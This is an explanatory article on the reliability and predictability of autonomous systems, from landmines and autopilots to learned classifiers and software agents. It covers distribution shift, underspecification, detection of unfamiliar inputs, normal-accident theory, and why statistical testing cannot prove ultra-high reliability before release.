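# Predictability and reliability of autonomous systems

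## What reliability and predictability mean, and where the claim of narrow AI came from

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, without a person approving each step. Examples include aircraft autopilots, driverless taxis, air-defence guns that fire on incoming missiles, and software agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, a database or a code editor. Anyone who depends on such a system wants to know how often it fails, which is a matter of reliability, and what it will do in the situation at hand, which is a matter of predictability. An autonomous system can have one of these properties without the other, even though the two words are close to synonyms in ordinary speech.

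One of the clearest accounts of the difference between reliability and predictability is *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war. It grew out of a June 2018 meeting where the ICRC brought together specialists in robotics and AI to see what lessons from civilian experience applied to weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Most of its concepts apply just as well to a car or a computer program.

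### From sensing to acting

The ICRC describes an autonomous system as a closed sense-think-act loop. Sensors take in information from the environment, control software processes it, and the machine acts on the result. The action alters what the sensors pick up next, and the loop runs again. A person switches the system on and may watch it, but the loop can repeat without human intervention.

Roboticists sometimes classify machines by how much their behaviour depends on the environment. A factory arm that repeats the same motion whatever happens around it is "automatic", a machine that adjusts to feedback is "automated", and one that combines feedback with its own analysis of the situation is "autonomous". The ICRC found no clear technical line between automated and autonomous systems and no general agreement on the terms. Their use also changes over time, and engineers who once thought of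 autopilots as intelligent now class them as automation.

The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016) defines autonomy as the ability to operate and adapt to changing circumstances with little or no human control, and counts automated financial trading as an example. *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Scholz and Reid, 2018) adds that an agent must persist, so one whose first action destroys it has not shown autonomy. None of these definitions requires learning, and a very crude device can qualify under the ICRC's.

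How predictable a system is depends a great deal on how its software turns sensor readings into a choice. In a rule-based system, programmers write the rules for that choice. Many air-defence weapons work this way. The sensors detect an object, and the software fires the weapon if the object's speed and trajectory fall within set ranges. The same input gives the same output, and anyone with the source code can trace why.

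In machine learning, a computer derives the rule from data, rather than a person writing it. The National Science and Technology Council gives the example of a company that wants to catch fraudulent log-ins. The company collects past log-in attempts, each labeled as fraudulent or not, and splits them into a training set and a test set. It chooses a model, a mathematical structure with adjustable parameters (often many millions), and an objective function, which scores how well the model's answers match the labels. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the score. The company uses the test set to estimate how well the finished model will do on cases it wasn't trained on.

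Reinforcement learning moves even further from hand-written rules. The developer supplies a goal, such as winning a game, and the software finds a strategy by trial and error. The ICRC compares the result to a drop of water landing on an unknown mountain, where one can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below but not which route it will take.

People often call learned systems "black boxes", which is slightly misleading. As the National Science and Technology Council points out, engineers know everything about a trained model's decision procedure with mathematical precision. There may just be too much of it for anyone to interpret. Real systems also combine learned behaviour with written rules. Self-driving cars of the late 2010s generally used learned software to recognise objects and hand-written rules to decide how to respond. Most developers stop the learning before they release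 a system, because one that keeps learning in use can drift away from the version they tested. The distinction between written rules and learned behaviour is still easy to lose. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises treaties and policies for not separating conventional autonomous weapons from AI-powered ones.

### Reliable and unpredictable at once

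The ICRC uses "reliability" to mean how consistently a system works as intended, measured by how often it fails over many uses. Predictability concerns a particular use. In the broad sense, it means knowing what will happen when the system is used in a particular situation, and in the narrow sense, it means knowing how the system produces its behaviour. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), makes nearly the same distinction in saying that AI should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons.

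The ICRC's best example is the anti-personnel landmine, which contains no AI. It explodes when something over a certain weight presses on it. A well-made mine does so every time, so it is highly reliable. Its mechanism is very simple, so it is also highly predictable in the narrow sense. But it is highly unpredictable in the broad sense, because the person who lays it does not know whether a soldier, a farmer or a child will step on it, or whether that will happen tomorrow or in twenty years. That unpredictability led to indiscriminate killing and injury in most places where armies used mines, and in 1997 to a treaty that bans them.

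An anti-radar loitering weapon, which is far more advanced, shows the same pattern. It flies over an area until it detects a specific type of radar signal, then dives on the source and detonates. Even if it detects the right signal every time and attacks nothing else, the operator who launches it does not know which radar it will hit, when, or who will be standing nearby.

The ICRC's definition of predictability is somewhat ambiguous. It defines predictability as knowledge of how a system will function in any given circumstances. If those circumstances include a child stepping on the pressure plate, the mine's behaviour is perfectly predictable, so the example works only if "circumstances" means what the user knows at the moment of activation. On that reading, broad unpredictability can come from two gaps in the user's knowledge. The user may not know which situation the system will meet,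 or may not know how the system will respond to it. With a mine, only the situation is in doubt, whereas with a learned image classifier the response may be in doubt as well, even to a photograph the developer already has. A remedy for one gap may not address the other; better insight into the software, for example, would not prevent mine casualties.

A system can also be unreliable but predictable. The owner of a worn vending machine that jams one time in ten knows how it works, how it jams and what will happen when it does.

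A long enough record can justify confidence in a system that nobody understands, but only in the kinds of situation that have already come up. To say anything about what the system will do in other situations, a user needs some grasp of how it works. Weapons law gives another reason to care about the process, since commanders have to foresee the effects of an attack, and the ICRC treats predictability of both process and outcome as important for meeting that duty. Both concerns remain. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still lists the "black box" nature of AI among the technical risks of military systems, and the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a commentary on military law, opens with the question of whether an AI process with an unexplainable outcome can count as discriminating, meaning that it properly tells lawful targets from protected people.

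### Why the design alone settles neither

Manufacturers and buyers like to speak of reliability as if it were a feature of the product, like weight. According to the ICRC, neither reliability nor predictability is an inherent property of a system's technical design. Both depend also on the environment, on how the system interacts with it, and on how complex the task is. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose one could list every situation *s* that a system might meet. Its overall failure rate would then be

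failure rate = sum over all *s* of (chance of meeting *s*) × (chance of failing in *s*)

How often a system fails depends on its design, which determines the chance of failure in each situation, and on where it is used, which determines how often each situation comes up. For example, a hypothetical system might fail in one of every 100,000 ordinary situations and one of every ten unusual ones. Where unusual situations make up one in a million, it fails about once in 99,000 situations. If the same system is moved to a place where they make up one in a thousand, it fails about once in 9,100, roughly eleven times as often.

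The formula is hard to apply in an open environment, which is a setting whose possible situations no one can list in advance, such as a city street or the internet. People can only estimate the sum there from a sample of situations. UNIDIR's *Publications on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Military Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the resulting failures as "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", meaning that users can be sure some failures will happen but cannot say which ones.

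According to the ICRC, it is much easier to make an aircraft autopilot predictable and reliable than a self-driving car, partly because airspace is less complex and less varied than a city street. An autopilot's basic job is to hold a height, a speed and a course, which instruments report as numbers. The car has to work out from camera images and other sensor data that one shape is a pedestrian and another a shadow. Its recognition software may label an object "94% pedestrian", but it is far from obvious what that figure implies about whether the car will brake in time. The street also produces edge cases, rare situations that may make a system fail, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

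An aircraft autopilot has the advantage of seldom encountering anything new in its surroundings. But a car in trouble can usually stop, which an aircraft cannot do in mid-air, although stopping suddenly on a busy highway is also dangerous. A sudden switch from autopilot to manual control can be catastrophic if the pilot has lost track of what the plane is doing.

Restricting where and how people use a system can therefore make it more predictable without changing its software. A system's operating domain, as engineers call it, is the stated conditions of place, weather, task and time in which it may act on its own. A domain that excludes snow removes every snowy situation from the sum. The ICRC (2022) later proposed similar limits for weapons, covering the types of target and the duration, area and situations of use. Such limits help less when a system is valuable only because it can go anywhere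 and attempt anything.

### What "narrow AI" meant

In April 2017 Alex Zelinsky, then Australia's chief defence scientist, asked in the foreword to the book by Abbass and colleagues where all the general-purpose robots were after a century of predictions about them. Zelinsky suggested that perhaps the machines could not deal with the unpredictability of open environments, that they were not smart enough, or that people could not trust them.

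Experts at the time had a standard term for the "not smart enough" part, "Narrow AI", which the National Science and Technology Council used for systems that address specific application areas, such as strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. "General AI" meant a notional future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Narrow systems could still perform well. In a well-known image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people. But each application seemed to need its own methods, so nobody could turn a good game-playing system into a translator. The council saw a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and agreed with what it took to be the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. Past experience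 supported this view. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

A year later the AI Index, a project to measure progress in the field, warned that a machine may excel at a task and yet "performance may degrade dramatically if the task is modified even slightly" (quoted in BloombergQuint's *Artificial Intelligence Still Isn't a Game Changer*, 2017). The Index observed that a person who reads Chinese characters probably also understands spoken Chinese and can recommend a dish in a Chinese restaurant, whereas an AI system that could read the characters did not have those other abilities. In MIT Technology Review's *Progress in AI isn’t as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017), Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the Index, said that systems trained to classify images or recognise speech could not do much else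 and could not adapt when the task changed slightly.

So to call a system "narrow" was to claim that it could do only the job it was built for, and that it was brittle, meaning it might fail at that job after a small change.

Experiments from those years support the claim of brittleness. Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to play Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. After 43 million frames of play it scored 302. They then changed how the game looked but not its rules. The score dropped to 3 with a stationary rectangle in the background, to 2 with green lines, and to 0 with diagonal lines or a square that moved now and then. Retraining the network on the altered game took at least as long as training a new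 one from scratch. *Schema Networks* (2017) similarly reports that a player trained only on the standard layout adapted poorly to a wall in the middle of the screen.

Gamrian and Goldberg fixed the failure by training a second network to redraw each altered frame so that it looked like the original game. Given the redrawn frames, the old player scored between 300 and 362 without any further training. It had still been able to play Breakout, but its skill depended on the exact look of the screen. This result is strong evidence only about networks that, like these, have experienced nothing but one game.

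In 2019 the ICRC observed that, because of their unpredictability, civilian autonomous robots generally did only simple tasks in simple environments where the risks were fairly low. This reflected people's caution about what to entrust to machines as much as what the machines could do.

"Narrow" no longer describes the range of tasks AI can do. A single general-purpose model can write software, solve olympiad mathematics at gold-medal level and hold a conversation, with no separate method for each. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) go further in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, arguing that current language models already have general intelligence by any reasonable standard, ten years after the White House report put it decades off. Marcus objects in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks, which test specific abilities under controlled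 conditions, does not amount to general intelligence. This dispute is largely about definitions, and its outcome doesn't change the range of tasks the models can do. One premise of Chen and colleagues' argument matters more for reliability: general intelligence does not require perfection, since no human is perfect, as Johnson explains in an account for the University of California. A system can therefore be general and still unreliable. The second International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment from February 2026 quoted by the blog barnoldlaw (2026) in *AI Safety*, calls the performance of leading systems "jagged" because they still fail at some seemingly simple tasks. According to another passage from the report, cited in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, even developers often find it difficult to predict how their models will behave. The question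 now is whether a system that can attempt almost anything will consistently do the particular job it is given.

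## Why learned behaviour fails in unfamiliar conditions

The Breakout player that lost its skill when green lines appeared on the screen is a mild example of a general problem. Developers build and test a learned system in one set of situations, and users then use it in another. Theory can explain why this is risky and sometimes quantify the risk, but quantifying it usually requires facts about the new conditions that nobody has yet.

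### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter that has learned from one person's work email. If the same person installs it at home, it will probably discard many personal messages, because its training data contained very few like them.

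To measure the damage, theorists start with a loss, a score between 0 and 1 for how wrong a system's response is. The average error under a given set of conditions is the earlier failure-rate sum, with the loss in each situation in place of the chance of failing there. A situation here includes both what the system senses and what the right response would be. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average error is simply the failure rate. The chances of meeting each situation differ between training and use, so the average error does too. The total variation distance measures how different the two sets of chances are. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one event, so it is 0 when the conditions are identical and 1 when nothing that happens in one could happen in the other. The basic result is

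|average error in use − average error in training conditions| ≤ total variation distance

A shift in conditions makes some situations more common and others rarer. A system's error rises most if it always fails in the situations that became more common and never fails in those that became rarer. The increase then equals the amount of probability that moved, which is the total variation distance.

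The bound can be far too pessimistic. When the earlier hypothetical system moved to a place with more unusual situations, its failure rate rose to about one in 9,100. The distance between the two places is about 0.001, so the bound allows a rate of up to about one in 990.

With images, the bound is usually useless. Every altered Breakout frame contained something that no training frame did, so the total variation distance was 1 and the bound did not rule out any error, however large. The distance would also have been 1 if a single corner pixel had changed colour in every frame, a change that might have been harmless. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), another survey, confirms that total variation tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from a finite sample. According to Redko and colleagues, the bound is also loose because it does not depend on which models the developer is choosing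 among.

Theorists can partly remedy this by counting only the differences that could make two of the candidate models disagree. Developers can estimate this narrower distance from unlabelled data, provided the class of candidate models is not too complex. But the new bound also includes the lowest combined error that any single candidate could achieve under both sets of conditions. To know that error, developers need correct answers for the new conditions, which they often don't have.

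A model does not necessarily become less accurate when data are far from what it was trained on. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses general-purpose models for tables of data, which make the same guess every time when the data are very unfamiliar. On a forestry dataset, that guess was a poor match for the species that grow at high elevations. On an income dataset, the guess was "low income". For women, it was more accurate than the model's usual predictions, because fewer of them had high incomes.

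### Underspecification

A system can also fail in use because its test scores did not show exactly what it had learned. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out test data. Which of these models the developer gets depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the starting parameters.

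The paper's simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of *D* days. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, and the early data determine only that difference. If it is 0.1 per day, the early case counts fit β = 0.2 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.6 with *D* = 2 equally well, but the first epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once and the second with about 1.5%.

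Neural networks that perform almost equally well on familiar data can differ much more on unfamiliar data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on distorted ones, and accuracy on one type of distortion did little to predict accuracy on another. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings, two copies gave different answers 51% of the time, compared with 25% on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

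The team also trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again differing only in random starting values, and tested them on images from a type of camera not used in training. Accuracy varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration (the match between stated confidence and how often a system is right) on the four familiar cameras, but markedly different calibration on the fifth. The evidence from skin-condition classifiers was weaker. The variation between versions looked larger than chance would explain for only one skin type, and the team treats that result as exploratory.

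Underspecification differs from misleading data in what happens when a model is retrained. In one study that D'Amour and colleagues cite, a skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so retraining on them would tend to produce the same flaw. By contrast, when a training procedure is underspecified, retraining can produce different flaws each time. A developer who updates a model therefore can't assume that the new version will perform in use as the old one did, even if their test scores match.

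Language models may have a related weakness. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models that reason with access to all their earlier text to models that solve each subtask in isolation. Isolation offers little advantage under training conditions. In new conditions, however, a model with full access can fail because it learned a shortcut that fits the training data but relies on text outside the subtask. The model could have learned the correct rule, but training favours the shortcut because it is simpler.

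### Situations of a new kind

D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour that a system needs. Such tests work only for conditions that somebody has thought of. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons why developers will always miss some. People will invent new objects after the system goes on sale, customers will use it in places its developers never considered, and events that are each unlikely will sometimes happen together.

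Classifiers face what Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, calls the open category problem. *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World* (Creighton, 2018), an interview with Dietterich, explains that the usual training method implicitly assumes the world contains only a fixed list of, say, a thousand kinds of object. When the classifier encounters an object of another kind, it still assigns one of the thousand labels.

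Dietterich's remedy is to give each object an anomaly score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A car might then slow down and pull over. The threshold is hard to set because nobody has labelled examples of the unknown. Dietterich's team used a large unlabelled sample from the field, such as footage from cars on highways, and an estimate of what fraction of the objects in it were unfamiliar. As long as that estimate is not too low, the method will, with high probability, catch a chosen share of unfamiliar objects, such as 99%.

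This was the first theoretical guarantee of its kind, but meeting it can produce many false alarms. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018), the team's technical paper, includes tests in which 1% of the objects were unfamiliar. With samples of 10,000, one version of the method caught 98% of the unfamiliar objects but also flagged 36% of the familiar ones. Another version cut false alarms to 3% and caught 91%. The guarantee also assumes that the field sample is representative, so it doesn't extend to objects that people invent later. More accurate classifiers aren't always better at detecting unfamiliar inputs either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 versions of ResNet-50 and finds that detection improved with accuracy only up to about the level of the standard version, with no simple relation across the whole set.

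A system that correctly detects unfamiliar conditions must still find a safe response. Dietterich's rule of thumb is to remove energy from the system, but if a car detects unfamiliar snow on an icy road, braking hard could cause a crash.

It is possible to estimate how often a system will meet something new without knowing what the new thing will be. The method goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who were trying to break the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). Suppose a company has logged 10,000 hours of a delivery robot's work and has sorted the hours by the kind of situation the robot met. Most kinds came up many times, but 60 came up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, as Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, set it out, is

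chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (observations) = 60 ÷ 10,000 = 0.6%

In each further hour, the robot has about a 0.6% chance of meeting a kind of situation that is not in the log, or about one every 167 hours. A fleet that runs a total of 1,000 hours a day would at first meet about six such situations a day.

The method works because each hour in the log can be treated as a new observation and compared with the other 9,999. Exactly 60 hours would have presented a new situation, because their kind appears nowhere else in the log. Chance could easily move that count by 15 or so either way, which puts the estimate between roughly 0.45% and 0.75%. Lee and Böhme used a search algorithm to find estimators with about 80% of the Good-Turing estimate's mean squared error, a useful but modest gain.

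The estimate's assumptions matter more than its precision. It requires independent observations from one fixed set of conditions, so 10,000 hours of data collected in summer are of little use for winter. It gives only the total probability of all unseen kinds of situation, not the probability of each, and a system won't necessarily fail when it meets a new kind of situation.

The answer also depends on what counts as a "kind". *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extended the Good-Turing idea to body-worn motion sensors. Sorting one dataset by activity alone gave 14 kinds of situation. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78, while the share of the data in kinds with few examples rose. Under a still finer scheme, about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. The dataset was small, about 1,500 five-second windows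 from two people, but the difficulty is general. Ideally a kind would group situations that the system handles alike, but for a learned system nobody knows that grouping in advance, and most people would have put Breakout with green lines in the same kind as ordinary Breakout.

### Accidents that arise from interaction

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents come from how a system's parts combine, and that studying each part separately will not reveal them. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises the theory, which applies to systems with both complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that operators cannot follow, and tight coupling, where trouble in one part spreads to the rest before anyone can step in. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because he considered them inevitable.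 Management can't easily remove both properties, because giving local staff more freedom loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while central control reduces complexity but tightens the coupling.

Extra safety equipment can make matters worse. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and added to the operators' confusion.

Williams and Yampolskiy also describe an early case involving adaptive controllers, which engineers built in the 1970s and 1980s to estimate how the system they controlled behaved and tune their own settings to match. Some ran steadily for a long time, oscillated wildly, and then settled again. During the calm period, the system's signals varied too little to keep the controller's estimates accurate, so the estimates drifted. The oscillation then supplied the varied data that corrected them. Designers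 could not foresee this by studying the controller alone, because it happened only when the controller was running a real system.

High-reliability theorists, who disagree with Perrow, study organisations that do dangerous work for long periods without major accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attribute this record to practices such as constant training, backup systems, vigilance for small problems and putting safety first. These organisations avoid Perrow's dilemma by letting local staff make decisions while a strong shared culture keeps everyone's goals the same. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) adds that they prepare to recover from failures as well as to prevent them.

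The two theories are easier to reconcile if we consider how organisations change over time. Williams and Yampolskiy favour an account in which an organisation can be highly reliable for years while its good safety record makes staff complacent and daily practice drifts away from written procedure. An emergency then requires close coordination that the staff can no longer manage. This drift seems to be common. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) cites a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail that found it in all five industries.

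Both theories are hard to test. Calling an accident "inevitable" means little in practice without a rate, since an accident that comes once in ten thousand years will probably never happen in a plant's lifetime. Researchers choose high-reliability organisations for their good records, so it is hard to tell how much of the record is due to the organisations' habits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who applies Perrow to an AI deployment has to describe the actual interactions. His theory applies well to a chain of software agents that act on each other's output within seconds, but not to an agent that drafts a report for someone to read the next day.

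### How far broad training helps

These arguments are much weaker if few inputs are unfamiliar to the system. The ImageNet training set has about 1.3 million photographs, mostly of natural scenes, whereas a current general-purpose model has learned from a large part of the text and images on the internet. Almost anything it is given may resemble something in its training data.

There is good evidence that models which are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures, and found that the two accuracies were closely related. This held across different designs, amounts of data and lengths of training, with exceptions that included some artificial distortions and a set of tissue images. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*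 (2025) notes the same tendency in language models. Size itself may not be what makes larger models more reliable. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), larger image classifiers lost less accuracy on unfamiliar data, but their higher accuracy on familiar data explained the advantage.

This is compatible with the experiments on underspecification, in which ordinary accuracy predicted almost nothing, because D'Amour and colleagues compared copies whose ordinary scores were nearly equal, while Miller and colleagues compared models whose scores differed widely. D'Amour and colleagues' own results fit both findings. They also tested a larger classifier that had first learned from a much bigger image collection. It scored 86.2% on ordinary photographs and 52.0% on ObjectNet, twice ResNet-50's 25.9%. Its copies still varied, and on images with altered contrast they varied more than the ResNet-50 copies did. Buying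 a better model is therefore a sound way to improve average performance, but it is much less useful for predicting how a particular copy will behave in a particular condition.

Broad training may help mostly by covering more of the conditions a system will meet. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, became known for recognising objects in sketches and paintings, a task earlier classifiers had failed at. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found at least 16 million such pictures in a web collection of the kind used to train CLIP models. They then trained CLIP models on 57 million natural images, with sketches and paintings filtered out, and performance on drawings dropped markedly. They conclude that web-scale training creates only an illusion of generalisation. Users still benefit, since a system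 that has seen millions of sketches can handle sketches, but this doesn't mean it can handle a style it has never seen.

Newer work on reasoning has found a similar pattern. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that the gains from training on tasks that combine several skills persisted when the structure of the problems changed, but were modest when the problems needed new skills.

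Current models can do more than repeat what they have seen. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the easy questions that the best models sometimes get wrong, mentions AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, as a sign of what those models can now do. New mathematics of that kind can't be copied from training data. But a car that meets a strange object in the road has to respond acceptably the first time, while a proof can go through many failed attempts before a checker accepts one.

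The remaining gaps are also hard for people to predict. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) finds that image models typically beat people on familiar pictures, while people often do better on heavily blurred ones. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) sets visual puzzles such as counting tangled loops. The best of six leading models in mid-2026 solved 9 of the 85 puzzles (11%), while three people averaged 96%. A user who knew only how well these models write code would not have expected this result. It isn't clear whether the models failed because the puzzles were unfamiliar or because they lacked a more basic visual skill, and later models may do better.

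Theory alone can't establish how much unfamiliar conditions will affect a given system. Every estimate also needs information from where the system will be used, whether that is correct answers for the new conditions, a representative log or a description of what the system connects to. Theory also can't establish whether broader training makes autonomous systems more reliable overall, because people give more capable systems more varied work. If broader training cuts the number of unfamiliar situations a system meets to a tenth, but its owner then moves it to a place where such situations are ten times as common, it will meet as many as before.

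## How much testing would prove a system reliable

The most direct way to measure how often a system fails is to run it many times in the conditions where people will use it and count the failures. This works well when an occasional failure is acceptable. But people expect cars and aircraft to fail so rarely that developers cannot finish this testing before they have to decide whether to release the system.

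### The 3/p rule

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each task, whatever happened on earlier tasks. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If that chance is 5% or less, a run of *n* successes is good evidence that the true failure rate is below *p*, because a system that bad would rarely have managed it. Setting the chance to exactly 5% gives

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

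since ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

A software agent that issues refunds might have to get 99.9% of them right. Here *p* is 0.001, so the agent needs about 3,000 correct refunds in a row to show this. Many copies of an agent can work at once, so the hard part is usually finding someone to check 3,000 results.

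An agent that just meets the target has only a 5% chance of passing this test. To have a 90% chance, an agent would have to make no more than about one mistake in 28,000 refunds. The 95% figure is also easy to misread. It is the chance that the test rejects an agent that falls just short of the target, not the chance that an agent that passes meets the target. If a company tests 100 agents that all fall just short, about five will pass.

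A test that allows one mistake needs about 4,700 refunds, and one that allows two needs about 6,300. Before starting, the tester has to choose how many mistakes to allow. If the tester plans for 3,000 refunds and extends the test to 4,700 only after a mistake, a poor agent gets a second chance, and one right at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### Road deaths and aircraft software

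American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/*p* rule, a driverless car would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

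That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If people do die, testers have to estimate the death rate, and the estimate is more precise when it is based on more deaths. A count of *x* random events typically varies by about √*x*, so its relative error is about 1/√*x*. To estimate the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, testers need to observe (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

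The table gives the miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated at 95% confidence, and how long 100 cars would take to drive them. The mileage in the last row also gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
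| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Smaller improvements take many more miles to show. If the car's death rate were 5% lower than human drivers' instead of 20% lower, the test would take 215 billion miles.

The fleet of 100 cars is only an assumption. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, pointed out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet of that size would mostly be carrying customers, so Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that test driving can't prove the death rate before release still holds. A large fleet lets a company measure the rate after release, as driverless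 taxi operators now try to do.

Aircraft software has to meet far stricter targets, which engineers call ultra-high reliability. To show a rate of no more than one failure in a billion hours, the 3/*p* rule requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take 10,000 computers 34 years. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a target ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. A single copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also concluded in 1993 that testing to such targets is infeasible.

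Fixing bugs as they are found can make a program more reliable, but bugs that rarely cause failures take a long time to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on an experimental program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

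Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If their failures are independent, two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. If one failure in a thousand were common to both, they would fail together about once in 100 million hours. According to Butler and Finelli, experiments can't establish independence at this level, since that would take as much testing as measuring the system's reliability directly.

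Systems that act rarely are an exception, because testers can run through their inputs much faster than they arrive in real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day could be tested to their target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. The main software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Britain, is a practical example. Its target was one failure per 1,000 demands, according to Salako and Zhao (2022) in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. About 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure would support that target with 99% confidence.

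Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, but probably not practical in every case. Safety standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is feasible.

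### What the calculation takes for granted

The 3/*p* rule treats the tests as independent. But 3,000 refund requests that differ only in the customer's name are not much better evidence than one. Salako and Zhao consider the extreme case, in which the result of the first test determines all the rest. A system that fails one time in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of a perfect record, however long the test.

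They also calculate how a small doubt about independence affects an assessor's confidence. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that successes tend to follow successes. On the most pessimistic reading of that doubt, confidence in the system rises with the number of failure-free tests, peaks and then falls towards zero. This happens because a system with any real failure rate should fail eventually, so as the perfect record grows, it becomes more plausible that the tests are too easy or that the checker is missing mistakes. Preliminary results suggest that the effect is much weaker if the assessor thinks the software may have no faults at all, but few people would think that of a learned system.

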